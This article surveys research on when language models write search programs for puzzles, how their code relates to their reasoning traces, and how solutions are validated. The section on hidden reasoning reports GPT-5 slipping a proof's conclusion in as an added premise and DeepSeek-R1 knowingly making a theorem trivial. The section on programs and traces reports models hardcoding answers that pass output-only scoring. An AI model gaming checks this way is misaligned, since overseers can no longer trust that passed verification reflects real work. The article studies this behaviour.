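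Models that used code didn't always use it to search. Given the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that looped over the possible orders of the numbers and tried operators between them. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets, or 7,680 expressions, which a computer can try almost instantly. One solution is 12 × (6 − 4) × 1 = 24. GPT-4o-mini instead proposed (12 − 6) × 4 + 1 and ran Python to evaluate it, which gave 25. Its next guess, (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), gives 13. GPT-4o-mini was still searching in text and using Python as a calculator, so a count of code runs would overstate how often it used code to search.

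This also helps explain why telling a model to use code often failed. When the prompt demanded code, the models always wrote some, but in the Game of 24 it often only tested a guess. The wording and the setup made a large difference to GPT-4o:

| Setup for GPT-4o | Game of 24 puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Question only | 17% |
| Told to answer in text | 23% |
| Told to answer in code | 5% |
| Told to reason first, then answer in code | 11% |
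| Prompt from AutoGen, a framework for agents, joined to the question | 88% |
| The same AutoGen prompt as a system prompt | 18% |
| Code Interpreter | 18% |
| Code Interpreter, told to use code | 63% |

In the rows without Code Interpreter, the researchers ran any program once, after GPT-4o had finished its answer. When told to write code, GPT-4o scored 5 percent in that setup but 63 percent with Code Interpreter, probably because it could then see a guess fail and write something better. Such instructions are fragile. The AutoGen prompt worked very well for GPT-4o when joined to the question, but hardly at all as a system prompt, where developers usually put general instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored only 13 percent with the prompt joined to the question.

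Telling models with Code Interpreter to use code slightly raised GPT-4o's average score across all the tasks but lowered the averages of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. Some tasks need a program that is hard to write, and one program for BoxLift, a planning task, ran in an endless loop. Other tasks need little computation. On questions about dates, GPT-4o scored 88 percent in text and 64 percent when it had to answer in code.

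### A second model to make the choice

Yongchao Chen, who led the 2024 study, then worked on two ways to improve how models choose between text and code. *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) left GPT-4o unchanged and trained a much smaller Llama model to direct it. After each answer, the smaller model either accepts it or prompts GPT-4o to try text, try code, or write a more thorough program. GPT-4o often wrote programs with the answer already typed in, so a simple script also checks its code for loops, permutations and other signs of search.

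| Puzzle | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4o with Code Interpreter | GPT-4o with CodeSteer | o1 in text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 17% | 18% | 93% | 80% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Eight queens | 8% | 44% | 78% | 84% |
| Block World | 43% | 42% | 52% | 100% |

GPT-4o solved no sudoku puzzles in text but solved all of them with Code Interpreter, so it must have turned to code without being told to. It didn't do this in the Game of 24, although it could write a suitable program when directed. Some of CodeSteer's advantage comes from allowing up to five rounds, but extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 18 to 93 percent. Better direction helped only a little in Block World, where o1 solved every puzzle in text. Whether code is the right choice therefore depends on the puzzle and on how well the model reasons and programs.

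Nine of the 37 tasks in the CodeSteer test were not used to train the smaller model. GPT-4o's average on these tasks rose from 34.5 to 81.3, on a scale where 100 means matching the best method on every task. The smaller model had evidently learned something more general than which method suits each training task. But GPT-4o itself learned nothing, and these results measure only how much it gained from the smaller model's choices.

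### How training can teach the choice

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, trained the model that solves the tasks. They started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with at most 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate 6,500 successful solutions by GPT-4o, many of which switched between text and code. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts at problems more likely.

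The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, with adjustments of 0.1 points for correct formatting and for taking too many turns. Using code earned no extra reward, but a model could still learn when to use it because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a Game of 24 puzzle. Two succeed by writing a program that tries every expression, while three guess in text and fail. Ignoring the small adjustments, the average reward is 0.4, so the successful attempts are 0.6 above average and the others 0.4 below. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including the decision to start a program. On a question about dates, where text might succeed and code fail, the same rule would make the model more likely to use text.

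This works only if the attempts differ. If all five succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about which method is better. It also cannot learn that code works better in the Game of 24 if it never uses code there. Reinforcement learning therefore brought little improvement without the imitation stage. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the strength of the training signal is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. Training first on problems with mixed results raised the average gain from reinforcement learning from 3.4 to 9.3 points.

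The largest model's results on 37 tasks that it hadn't trained on were:

| Qwen2.5-14B | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Text only, before training | 44.1% |
| With an interpreter, before training | 44.4% |
| With an interpreter, after imitation | 60.1% |
| With an interpreter, after reinforcement learning | 72.4% |

Before training, access to an interpreter made almost no difference. After training, the model slightly outperformed GPT-4o with Code Interpreter, which scored 70.9 percent. The model probably learned both to choose code at the right time and to write better programs, but these scores can't separate the two effects. The prompt also suggested using code by telling the model that it could write Python for "efficient searching, optimization, and computing".

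In one Block World puzzle, the trained model wrote a depth-first search, which hit the 60-second time limit. It then switched to A*, got a list of moves, and wrote a third program to check them. Such checks became more common during reinforcement learning, although the reward depended only on the final result. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) uses the same two stages, and its reward likewise depends on the final answer.

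Developers can instead reward a model for using tools. *AIR* (2026), which trains models that read images as well as text, sets a lower and an upper threshold for the number of tool calls that earn a reward. If the lower threshold is set high, the model has trouble learning to use tools at all. Setting the upper threshold high speeds up learning but can lead to needless calls. How often a model writes code may therefore depend more on what its developer rewarded than on whether code suits the puzzle.

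### What 2026 models do with the option

We found no systematic count of how often frontier models choose to write code for puzzles. Khan and colleagues saw GPT-4o and o4-mini write breadth-first search for small River Crossing puzzles, but only in a few conversations. Chen, Liu and colleagues report one case in which GPT-5 failed to use its interpreter, which is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

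*HyperLogic* (2026), from Fudan University and Tencent, measures how much current models gain from having the option to write programs. It tested leading models at their highest reasoning settings on 100 long logic puzzles in Chinese, with too many possibilities to list in text. The models first answered without tools, then worked as coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they could write programs and install solvers. In a third test, they could also use a library made for logic puzzles.

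| Model | Text | Sandbox | Sandbox and library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |

Long reasoning hasn't closed the gap on big puzzles. Every model must have used the sandbox on many of them, because the models' scores would otherwise have stayed near their text-only scores. But the models ran inside Codex or Claude Code, which are built for programming, so the setup encouraged them to write code. The results don't show whether the same models would write a program for such a puzzle in an ordinary chat.

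*E-Bench* (2026) directly studies when models choose code, though on tasks with real-world products rather than puzzles. It gave models an optional tool for running code and repeated each task three times. The tasks on which models never used the tool were relatively easy, while those on which they always used it were the most demanding and showed large gains from code. These models chose much better than GPT-4o did in the Game of 24. However, their code mostly combined many calls to other tools into one script, so a model that uses code well on these tasks may still fail to recognise when a puzzle needs a search.

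Smaller open models often use tools too much. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged calls also removed useful ones, and accuracy fell most on hard tasks. When prompted to reason before acting, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B often wrote that they would call a tool without then making a valid call. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent.

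Even a careful count of how often models choose code would apply only to the setup tested. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested open models on a task about molecules and found that the wording of the prompt changed how often they called a tool. When three of the models used their built-in format for tool calls instead of plain text, each called the tool at least 94 percent of the time on average, and the wording hardly mattered. A fair measurement of how models choose on puzzles would have to vary both the prompt and the interface. To show which choice was right, it would also have to run each puzzle with code forbidden and with code required.

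*Codoku* (2026) counts the tool calls coding agents make on 300 puzzles that require reasoning about programs, and sorts the calls by purpose. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the most calls, with a median of 49 per successful run on small puzzles and 78.5 on large ones. Agents used tools heavily to search for candidate answers. But the paper warns that calls in its "search" category do not show that a run's overall strategy was search, since an agent can test a few candidates with code while solving most of the puzzle by reasoning. The counts also leave out failed runs, where an agent may have used too little code or the wrong kind.

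### Agents that write programs while playing

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by making moves. Because fewer moves earn a higher score, an agent can benefit from writing a simulator of the game as it understands it, then searching for a plan there without using real moves.

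Some agents write simulators because they are instructed to. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) has to maintain one program for the game's rules and another for planning, and an outside controller repeatedly prompts it to simplify them. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that this agent's prompt is about 600 lines long. They also describe Schema, a harness in which the agent writes a function that predicts the next board, tests it against past moves, and looks for plans by breadth-first search. A log full of search code from either system is evidence that the model can follow such instructions, but little evidence of what it would do without them.

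The way an agent makes its moves can also determine whether it writes code. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the winning entry, The Duck, plays by running Python in a live session, with the game's state already stored in variables. The second- and third-placed agents had to return each move in a fixed text format, so they could not write code. The Duck's model still chose what code to write, and its developers at Tufa Labs found that it did better when it improvised than when they gave it hand-made tools.

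*Code as Agent Harness* distinguishes what a system supplies from code that an agent initiates, and says that researchers have explored agent-initiated code relatively little. PRO-LONG provides a good example of such code. Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary coding agent a complete log of its moves and the resulting boards, along with a prompt of only about 30 lines. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator, replayed the logged moves through it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule it had got wrong. This is better evidence of a model's own initiative than the same program from Schema would be, although even a short prompt can suggest such a method, and one printed example doesn't show how common it was.

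*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tests whether ordering a simulator helps. All its agents could run Python. One had to keep only a written description of the game, while another also had to maintain a simulator and planning code. Each played 25 public games once with each combination of model and reasoning effort:

| Model and effort | Score with a description only | Score with a simulator as well |
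| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 |

Requiring a simulator helped in only one of the four cases. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* also tested a version that had to simplify its simulator and check it against every recorded move. This version scored highest in all four cases but used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the agent with only a description. A simulator seems worth the effort mainly when the agent also checks that the simulator is right.

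In a later run, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort completed all 183 levels while keeping only a description, with 41 percent fewer moves than the human baseline. The games are public, so it may have seen them in training. It was also free to write short programs, and the main results don't include how often it did. The run shows that the model could succeed without being told to build a simulator, but not that it reasoned only in text.

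ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the clearest first-hand account of the programs a leading model writes. In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra built a set of tools for each game, including board readers, simulators, search algorithms and planners. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with `maze_solver.py`, added programs for combat and for the patrols' movements, and wrote `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what happened.

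ARC Prize also tested Astra in a simpler harness, where it could carry notes from one move to the next. Astra invented a compact notation for recording which parts of a mechanism to move and in what order, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". No computer ran these code-like plans, so Astra had to work out their consequences itself. In a third harness, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 percent. ARC Prize mentions a sandbox for running code only in connection with PRO-LONG. If the third harness had no sandbox, Astra wrote search programs for a kind of game that it could almost always finish without them.

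## Whether the program does the searching

Even when the tool log shows that a program ran, the model may already have found the answer in its trace, much as GPT-4o-mini ran Python only to test its guesses in the Game of 24. Telling whether the program did the searching requires comparing it with the trace. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* for 2,000 answers from three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The "formalizers" in the title are models that translate a problem into a formal language and leave the search to other software.

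The researchers took 100 problems from each of four collections. In Calendar Scheduling, the task is to find a meeting time that suits everyone, and in Meeting Planning, it is to plan a route across a city to meet as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic consists of logic grids, and the fourth collection is a version of Block World with extra constraints. For each problem, Qwen and GPT-OSS wrote one program in Python and another in a language with its own solver (PDDL for Block World and Z3 for the rest). DeepSeek used only one language per collection because the model behind its online service changed partway through the study. In the Python and Z3 prompts, the researchers told the models to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

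### Three people and three chairs

The paper explains its labels with a small puzzle. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann somewhere to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Of the six possible orders, only Ann-Bob-Cy and Ann-Cy-Bob obey both rules.

Text in the trace counts as solver-like behaviour if it assigns, tests or rules out values that belong to the answer, as in "Cy can't have chair 1, and Bob needs Ann on his left, so Ann gets chair 1." Statements such as "I'll store each person's chair as a number" don't count, nor does restating the rules or working out what "left of" means.

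Suppose the trace ends with Ann in chair 1, Bob in 2 and Cy in 3. The program that follows can use this answer to different degrees:

| Label | What a program for the chairs might do | Number among the 1,791 programs that ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardcoded | Print "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" | 47 |
| Partly fixed | Put Ann in chair 1, as the trace decided, and search for the other two | 88 |
| Steered | Search all six orders under both rules, but prefer Bob as far left as possible because the trace put him there | 28 |
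| Independent | Search the orders under both rules, starting with 1, 2, 3, and print the first that works | 1,628 |

All four programs print the same line, but the first three kinds take all or part of the answer from the trace. A restriction that the model reads from the problem statement doesn't count as taken from the trace.

GPT-OSS hardcoded its answer to one Meeting Planning problem. In its trace, it worked out a plan to wait at Nob Hill until 10:58, travel 17 minutes to the Presidio and meet Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. Its program printed a list of sentences describing this plan. For another problem, its program added up the travel and meeting times, but only for the one visit the model had already chosen.

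### Solving the problem twice

Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85 percent of the traces and took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens. The solver-like paragraphs contained a complete answer in 77 percent of all traces. DeepSeek wrote an average of 6,123 solver-like tokens per trace and GPT-OSS wrote 575, but these made up a larger share of GPT-OSS's reasoning because its traces were much shorter.

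On Meeting Planning, traces averaged 10,971 solver-like tokens for the largest third of the problems and 3,873 for the smallest third. The logic grids showed a similar increase. This growth defeats the purpose of writing a program, because a description of the problem grows only with the number of people and rules, whereas a search can grow exponentially.

Of the programs that ran, 91 percent computed the answer from scratch, without using the work in the model's reasoning trace. When both the trace and one of these programs gave a complete answer, the two answers matched exactly in 88 percent of cases, so the program was usually repeating a search that the model had already finished in text.

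The extra work had no clear effect on accuracy. When Amonkar and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, an additional 1,000 solver-like tokens was associated with a gain of half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Traces with no solver-like text were 9 percentage points less accurate, mainly because 25 percent of their programs crashed, compared with 12 percent for other traces. Working through a problem may help a model write code that runs, but this comparison can't establish that.

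The problems were small enough that a model could often solve them without the program. When Qwen wrote Python, it also reached a complete answer in its trace for every logic grid and every Block World problem. On the grids, 96 of its 100 answers in the trace were correct, as were 95 of its programs. In Block World, 70 of 99 plans in the trace passed the validator, and 66 of its 100 programs were correct.

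On harder problems, a model has less to copy. Claude Opus 5 solved over three times as many *HyperLogic* puzzles with a sandbox as in text, so for most of the puzzles it solved with the sandbox, the programs presumably did work that it couldn't have done in text.

### When the trace is wrong

None of the 19 hardcoded programs that followed a wrong answer in the trace was correct, which is true almost by definition, because these programs print an answer that is already wrong. Of the 84 independent programs that followed a wrong answer, 32 percent were correct, so searching again by computer does catch some of the errors a model makes in text. Only one of the 13 partly fixed programs that followed a wrong answer was correct.

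Still, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The labels may have missed copying in some of them, but a misread rule could also produce matching answers. If a model reads "Ann is left of Bob" backwards, its trace may give the order Bob, Ann, Cy, and a program that searches independently under the reversed rule can return the same order.

When the answer in the trace was right, at least 93 percent of each kind of program were correct, including all 26 hardcoded ones. A test that scores only the output would therefore give full marks to a program that only prints the right answer.

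The overall figure of 9 percent for inherited answers is a poor guide to what another model would do, because it averages over models that behaved very differently. GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hardcoded programs, 40 of them for Meeting Planning in Python. DeepSeek and Qwen together wrote all 28 steered programs, most of which tried the friends in the order already chosen in the trace.

### Python, Z3 and PDDL

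Models did more of the solving in text when they had to write Python than when they had to write Z3. In Meeting Planning, solver-like text made up 38 percent of the average trace for Python and 18 percent for Z3. Z3 finds the order in which to visit friends, whereas in Python the model has to program a search over possible orders, and it often seems to have looked for a good order itself. The difference was only 6 percentage points for Calendar Scheduling, where the search is trivial in either language, and 3 for the logic grids.

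In Block World, the figure for Python was 16 points higher than for PDDL. That comparison is less reliable because the PDDL prompt included a file with the start and goal already written out, while the Python prompt described them in words.

Doing less of the solving in text didn't always lead a model to write a better program. Of the 100 Z3 programs Qwen wrote for Meeting Planning, 71 produced no output. Qwen's Z3 failures came mostly from calling functions that don't exist.

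### Warnings and placeholders

Amonkar and colleagues also tried to stop the models from solving the problems in text. They first added a warning to the prompt and tested two versions of it. In one, they told the model not to work out the answer and then write code that just prints it. In the other, they told it not to do arithmetic with the given values before writing code. Both versions contrasted a good response to a word problem about wages with a bad one.

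The warnings cut the solver-like share of the traces from 20 percent to between 14 and 15 percent, and accuracy didn't change. GPT-OSS almost stopped hardcoding in Meeting Planning, going from 40 such programs to 0 with one warning and 1 with the other. But it still wrote 15 and 7 partly fixed programs, respectively, compared with 11 before. Even when it no longer typed in the whole answer, it sometimes kept an order of visits it had chosen in the trace.

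In the more effective method, the researchers replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder, which withheld the information a model needs to solve the problem. A calendar problem, for example, is to find a time when Person1 and Person2 can meet for D1, between T3 and T5 on Day1, given that Person2 is busy from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The placeholder numbers are shuffled, so T2 may be later or earlier than T4. The program receives the real values, such as 9:00 for T3, only when it runs.

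On the two scheduling collections, placeholders cut solver-like tokens by 97 percent, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. The two warnings cut them by only 32 and 18 percent on the same problems. Accuracy with placeholders was 2.6 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

The placeholder method also tests whether correct answers come from the program's search or from the trace, since either is possible with an ordinary prompt. Placeholders hide when people are busy, so the model can't work out when they are free, and the program has to compute any correct answer. If the programs had generally depended on answers from the traces, accuracy should have fallen with placeholders. It didn't, so the models could write working programs without solving the problem first.

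For GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, accuracy even rose from 66 to 82 percent. It solved 28 problems that it had failed with the ordinary prompt, and for 13 of those, its earlier program had contained something copied from the trace. Copying had apparently caused some of the earlier failures.

The method makes some models reason at greater length. Qwen's reasoning grew by 54 percent, and the longest traces the researchers read dealt with values the program might receive, such as an interval ending at 24:00. GPT-OSS's reasoning shrank by 31 percent. The researchers also tried putting five problems in one prompt, but this shortened all reasoning about equally and lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

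Placeholders work only if a problem's values are separate from its structure, which is why the study used them only for scheduling. They would also suit the jug puzzle, where a program could receive the capacities and target at run time. A reader would still have to read the code to see whether it searches, because a program can instead apply a known rule, as the recursive program for Tower of Hanoi does.

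### How far to trust the labels

Most of these figures depend on labels from another language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, because the traces were too long to label by hand. One of the researchers labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing Gemma's labels, and the two agreed on 103. This agreement is good support for the finding that solver-like text is common, though all the human labels came from one person.

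The evidence on how many programs inherit an answer is weaker. A researcher who could see Gemma's evidence checked 30 programs that Gemma had labelled as inheriting and agreed on 28. The researcher checked only ten that Gemma had labelled independent and agreed on all of them. But if Gemma had missed copying in 5 percent of the independent programs, a check of ten would still find no errors about 60 percent of the time. At that error rate, the true number of inheriting programs would be about 244 instead of 163. The count also leaves out 209 programs that were missing, failed or printed nothing.

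Block World is the only move puzzle, and when the models wrote Python for it, solver-like text appeared in all of Qwen's traces but only 56 percent of GPT-OSS's. These results are therefore a weak basis for predicting how a model would approach a river crossing or a sliding-tile puzzle.

### The same habit in other studies

An earlier paper from the same group supports the main finding with labels assigned by people instead of a model. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) labelled 160 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Fewer than half of R1's traces and fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about code. In most of the others, the models tried to solve the problem, and some of their programs just contained the answer. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked the models to reason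 their way to a general solution method before writing the program.

The two papers disagree about whether solver-like reasoning lowers accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, answering in text beat writing a program in about two-thirds of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. Amonkar and colleagues partly blamed solver-like reasoning for the programs' weaker results, but they had observed only that the two occurred together. The 2026 paper is the better test because it compares attempts at the same problem and uses placeholders that removed nearly all the solver-like text. Removing that text did not clearly change accuracy. The earlier paper's error analysis also suggests a different cause. Of the errors in meaning that it examined in Qwen3's programs, 95 percent were wrongly written constraints, such as a time window that ended two hours early.

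Other groups have seen similar behaviour in models that solve maths problems with an interpreter. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes models that work through a calculation in text and only then run code to check it. The models also often repeated a calculation in text instead of relying on the interpreter's result. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, point out that a model can copy a mistake from its text into a program as a fixed number, and the interpreter cannot detect the error.

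Hwang and colleagues also measured how often a model's final answer appeared anywhere in the output of its programs. It did in 74.3 percent of runs for a model called rStar2-Agent, 88.4 percent for one called ReTool, and 99.2 percent for their own model, which they had trained to write a short plan followed only by code. rStar2-Agent therefore took at least the last step to its answer in text about a quarter of the time. A high figure is only weak evidence that the programs did the searching, because a program that just prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" without searching for it would also count.

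Even a model that writes only code can reason in the comments. In one worked example that the researchers used to generate training data, a comment derives a formula for the greatest number of colours in a row of a grid, and the code below it only evaluates that formula.

### Models that hide their reasoning

Amonkar and colleagues left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because these models return at most a summary of their reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't measure how much of a problem the model solved before it wrote its program. They can still recognise a hardcoded program from its code, and they can often recognise a partly fixed one because it contains decisions that aren't in the problem statement. A steered program is harder to identify because, without the full trace, nobody can tell whether a model chose the earliest meeting time, for example, as a sensible default or to reproduce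 an answer it already had.

In a related study of logic problems, *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 translate premises and a conclusion into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-5 then had to supply a proof without changing the premises. The researchers compared the premises from the two steps and found that GPT-5 had added some in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they examined, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because any statement follows from itself.

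This resembles hardcoding, but GPT-5 may not have worked out the conclusion beforehand. It usually took more attempts in the runs where it added premises, so it may have assumed the conclusion because it couldn't prove it. In one such case, its final answer was "uncertain" even though Lean had accepted the proof. Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the translation and the proof together, and both models usually reported failure if they couldn't find a proof.

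DeepSeek-R1 made a different kind of error. In one example, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. R1 translated both into the same statement, which made the proof immediate. Comparing the two steps did not reveal the error, because R1 had made it in the first step. But R1 wrote in its trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial" before adopting it. If GPT-5 had made the same error, outsiders could not have seen such a remark, because its reasoning is hidden.

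The placeholder method avoids part of this problem because it requires only the model's programs and their output. An outsider could give a closed model the same problems with and without their values and compare the scores. If accuracy stayed about the same, the model could evidently write programs that find the answers on their own. A drop would be harder to interpret, since the programs written with the values might have relied on the hidden reasoning, or the model might be worse at writing general code. Amonkar and colleagues ran this comparison only on Qwen and GPT-OSS.

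## How solutions and search programs are checked

A solution can be checked the same way whether it came from a program or from text. How much checking it needs depends on what the model claims. A validator can check a plan by replaying it, but replay can't show that no shorter plan exists. If the model reports that a puzzle has no solution, there are no moves to replay. A claim that a program is correct for every puzzle of a certain kind covers puzzles that nobody has tried.

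| Claim | What refutes it | What establishes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This plan is valid | One illegal move, or a final state that misses the goal | Replaying the plan |
| This plan is shortest | One shorter valid plan | Proof that every shorter sequence of moves fails |
| No plan exists | One valid plan | A full search, or a set of states that contains the start, has no goal in it and that no move leaves |
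| This program is right for every instance | One wrong answer | A mathematical proof |

Replaying a plan takes little compute because the work grows only with the plan's length. Replay also finds the first illegal move, which is one reason *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses puzzles such as Block World and Sokoban, where software can check every step. The usual validator for problems written in PDDL is a program called VAL. According to *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), most systems use VAL to filter or repair a model's plans or to clean training data, and few use it to reward a model during training.

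The other claims can take as much work to check as the original search, but sometimes a short argument is enough. For example, nobody can measure 4 litres with jugs of 6 and 9 litres. Both jugs start with a multiple of 3 litres, and filling, emptying or pouring always leaves a multiple of 3 in each. This proves that no plan exists, without the need to list any states. A validator that only replays moves cannot accept such an answer. The same problem affected the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles.

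### Three faulty programs for the jugs

Suppose a model writes the jug program correctly except that `next_states` leaves out the two emptying moves. The search then reaches only eight states: (0,0), (3,0), (0,5), (3,5), (0,3), (3,2), (3,3) and (1,5). None of them has 4 litres in a jug, so the program reports that no solution exists. It still finds a shortest plan for 1, 2, 3 or 5 litres, so it would pass tests on those targets.

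A checker can refute the report without repeating the search. It applies the real rules to each of the eight states and checks whether any move leads to a state outside those eight. Emptying the small jug at (3,2) gives (0,2), which isn't one of the eight.

Another program might include all six legal moves but also allow pouring a single litre. Its plan is to fill the large jug, pour 1 litre into the small one and stop at (1,4). This is illegal because the jugs have no markings to measure 1 litre. Replaying the plan shows the error at the second move, since a legal pour from (0,5) ends at (3,2).

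A third program leaves out the move that fills the large jug from the tap. It returns an eight-move plan: (3,0), (0,3), (3,3), (1,5), (1,0), (0,1), (3,1), (0,4). Every move is legal, so a validator accepts the plan. The breadth-first search is also correct, so the plan is the shortest possible with the moves the program has. A checker needs the six-move plan or an independent search to detect that it isn't the shortest under the real rules.

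| Fault | Result for 4 litres | States reached if the search runs to the end | What catches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Six-move plan | 16 | |
| No emptying | "No solution" | 8 | A known plan, the state count, or a test that (3,2) leads to (0,2) |
| One-litre pours | Illegal two-move plan | 24 | Replay or the state count |
| No filling of the large jug | Valid eight-move plan | 16 | A known shortest length, or a test that (0,0) leads to (0,5) |

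A successor function is sound if every state it returns follows from a legal move, and complete if it returns all such states. The function with one-litre pours is complete but unsound, while the other two faulty functions are sound but incomplete. Cao and colleagues define the same properties for goal tests. A sound test accepts only goal states, and a complete test accepts all of them. The Game of 24 test that required exactly 24 was incomplete because rounding made it reject a correct answer.

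If the successor function and the goal test are sound, every plan the search returns is valid. They must also be complete for the search to reliably show that no plan exists or that a plan is shortest. The guarantees of breadth-first search hold only for the puzzle that its successor function describes.

### Feeding failed tests back to the model

In *Thought of Search*, a person read GPT-4's functions and explained the mistakes. Cao and colleagues replaced this person with automatic tests in a system called AutoToS, which they first presented at a workshop in 2024. People still write the tests, or have a model write them, but they no longer need to debug the code. For the Game of 24, the system works as follows:

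1. The model writes a successor function and a goal test.
2. Software runs the goal test on states with known answers. For example, [24] is a goal, but [24, 1] isn't, because one number is left over.
3. Software runs breadth-first search on a few example puzzles. It checks that each function finishes within a second, that the successor function doesn't alter the state it receives, and that each new state has exactly one number fewer.
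4. Software checks for missing successors. From [6, 6, 6, 6], for example, the function must produce [1, 6, 6], [6, 6, 12], [0, 6, 6] and [6, 6, 36].

When a test fails, the model receives the state that caused the failure and is asked to work out what went wrong before revising the function. It gets at most ten calls per function.

Checking that a state has one number fewer is only a partial test of soundness. It rejects obvious errors but doesn't confirm that the moves that pass are legal. A similar test for the jugs would require every move to leave at least one jug full or empty. That would catch (1,4), but it would miss a program that wrongly removes a litre from the full large jug, because the resulting state, (0,4), still has an empty small jug.

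Cao and colleagues tried five models on five kinds of problem, with five runs each. An outside validator checked every solution, and in Block World and Sokoban the solution also had to be shortest. These are the average scores for two of the models, with the partial soundness test in use:

| Problem | GPT-4o: first code | After soundness tests | After completeness tests | GPT-4o-mini: first code | After soundness tests | After completeness tests |
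| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 70% | 90% | 100% | 26% | 51% | 100% |
| Block World | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 21% | 83% |
| Mini crosswords | 40% | 60% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 76% | 93% | 93% | 0% | 73% | 97% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o needed between 2 and 5.8 calls on average, depending on the problem, and 2 is the minimum. GPT-4 with human feedback had needed 2.2 to 3.8. So the tests worked about as well as human feedback, at least on small and medium puzzles. Cao and colleagues left out larger puzzles so that failures would come from faulty code and not from a lack of time or memory.

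Some gains are smaller than they look, because the averages seem to include only runs that reached each stage. GPT-4o-mini's average on Block World rose from 21 to 83 percent with the completeness tests, but its best run scored 83 percent both before and after them, so the rise probably comes from worse runs dropping out.

A program can run without crashing and still be wrong. In Block World, several models' programs let the robot arm pick up a block while it was already holding one, which made the first block disappear from the puzzle. In the Game of 24, some programs removed every copy of a number, including copies they had not used. Given [6, 6, 6, 6], such a program would add two sixes and keep only [12].

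In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that let boxes and the player move onto squares that already held a box. When Cao and colleagues left out the partial soundness test, the program passed all its unit tests but had zero accuracy. They acknowledge that passing the tests does not guarantee soundness or completeness, so they also validated every solution. SearchBench's unit tests were even weaker because they did not check the puzzles' rules.

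### Letting the model guess and a validator decide

A validator can also help a model that doesn't write a search program. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which the model suggests a plan and outside programs called critics test it. If a critic finds a fault, the model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback may be a plain rejection, one error or a full list of errors. Critics that check correctness must be sound, but a language model may act as a critic of style.

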